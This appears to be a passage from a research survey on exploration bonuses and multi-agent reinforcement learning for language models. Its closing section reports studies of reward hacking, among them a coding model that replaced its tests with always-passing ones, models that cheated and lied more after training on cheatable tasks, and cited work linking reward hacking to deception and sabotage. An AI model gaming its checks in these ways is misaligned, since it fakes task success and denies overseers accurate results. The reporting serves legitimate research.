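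Here $q$ is the question and $o_t$ is the $t$-th of the response's $T$ tokens. The cap $|r|/\kappa$ keeps the bonus below the task reward. If $\kappa = 2$ and $\omega = 1$, a correct response with a reward of 1 can receive a bonus of at most 0.5. Because unsurprising responses get little bonus, confident mistakes receive the lowest reward.

When Dai and colleagues kept the weight $\omega$ high at first and then cut it abruptly, Qwen3-4B-Base's average over four maths benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 50.6. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2.

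Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure how much a response's features $h$ differ from those of other responses:

$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

If every kind of response had its own separate feature, this bonus would equal $1/(\lambda + N)$, where $N$ is the number of times that kind has occurred, so it works like a visit count for continuous features. After training with the bonus, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did as well on a maths competition in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure without any training, to choose which of a model's responses to check. Strong models almost always benefited, but the weakest gained nothing or got worse, possibly because their features distinguish responses poorly.

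A bonus also helps little when the model already explores widely. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied a document-search agent whose original model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem. The agent was given an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. It could then solve four new problems but could no longer solve three others. Training on the task reward alone gave a larger net gain.

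### Training several models together

*Compositional RL* (2026) lists several ways to train a team of language models: training every model on the team's result, training one model against copies of itself, distilling a team into a single model, and training only the component that assigns or combines the work.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, use peer evaluation as an intrinsic reward, without checking answers against a known solution. One agent proposes a solution, another turn goes to criticising it, and a third to giving a score $\tau$ from 1 (the solution is wrong) to 3 (it is correct and the criticism is unhelpful). The rewards are

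$$r_{\text{solver}} = \frac{\tau - 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r_{\text{solver}}$$

A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, and a score of 2 gives each of them 0.5, so they can't both gain when a bad solution is praised. The scorer gets 0 for any valid score and −1 for an unreadable one, so it has no incentive to favor the solver or the critic, but also none to judge accurately. Each agent learns from the rewards for its own responses.

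Other methods assign credit more finely. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) samples several messages at the same point in a conversation and rewards the parts that share or request useful information. Early in training, models rarely ask useful questions, so the method adds a few demonstrations. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much each agent added to the result, so that an agent can't earn full reward by relying on its partner. If a team succeeds 80% of the time and would succeed 75% without agent 1, agent 1 gets credit for only 5 percentage points. The same paper argues that QMIX-style factorisation suits language poorly because a message can help in one context and harm in another.

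An influence reward requires that an agent's effect on others be measurable. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) makes this point about games where players vote on who is hiding a role. The outcome of a game depends on many things besides one message, so an agent learns to influence others only if training links its message to how they then vote.

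There is only weak evidence that joint training is worth the computation it requires. Xue and colleagues report improvements over untrained agents of up to 2.2 percentage points when an agent works alone and up to 19.8 in one multi-agent setup. With four agents, training uses 24 responses per question: eight solutions, eight criticisms and eight scores. A fair comparison would therefore be with a single model also trained on 24 responses per question, rather than with untrained agents.

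Punjwani and Goldblum held the number of updates fixed, but their explorers don't interact. In a single round, three explorers raised the student's score only from 48.9 to 49.5. Adding rounds raised pass@1 more than adding explorers did, and the gains levelled off after three explorers and four rounds.

Many multi-agent systems prompt several models without changing their weights. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions to two peers, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. GPT-5 and two older models usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one. Even an agent that tried each peer 25 times could choose wrongly, because the difference between the peers would be smaller than its standard error, but these agents stopped testing long before that. Choi and colleagues propose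 using an upper-confidence-bound rule to choose the peer for the agent. Prompting agents to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than choosing at random.

### When the model exploits the reward

The "novel garbage" in Punjwani and Goldblum's early runs was a response to an intrinsic reward, but ordinary task reward is enough to cause reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. A bonus that broadens the search could make it easier to find ways of fooling the checker, and GRPO gives a rare exploit the same large advantage as a rare correct solution. Restricting the bonus to responses that pass the check wouldn't help, because a successful exploit passes too.

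In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately gave a coding model permission to change the tests that determined its reward. During training, the model learned to replace the tests with ones that always passed, without being prompted to cheat. The researchers studied a fix that acts on the model's internal representations, but they acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

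The choice of training tasks also matters. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on coding tasks designed to be easy to cheat on. The models then cheated on 52% and 13% of problems in a separate benchmark, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after standard training on ordinary coding tasks. However, after the ordinary training, the models' rates of lying on another test still rose from about 18% to 25% and 23%.

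*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, exploited the reward substantially more often. The paper also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking during training sometimes coincided with deception and sabotage-like actions.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in text versions of small grid worlds where the reward differs from what the designer wants. Reinforcement learning didn't correct the models' behaviour, and the paper suggests that standard improvements to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough either.
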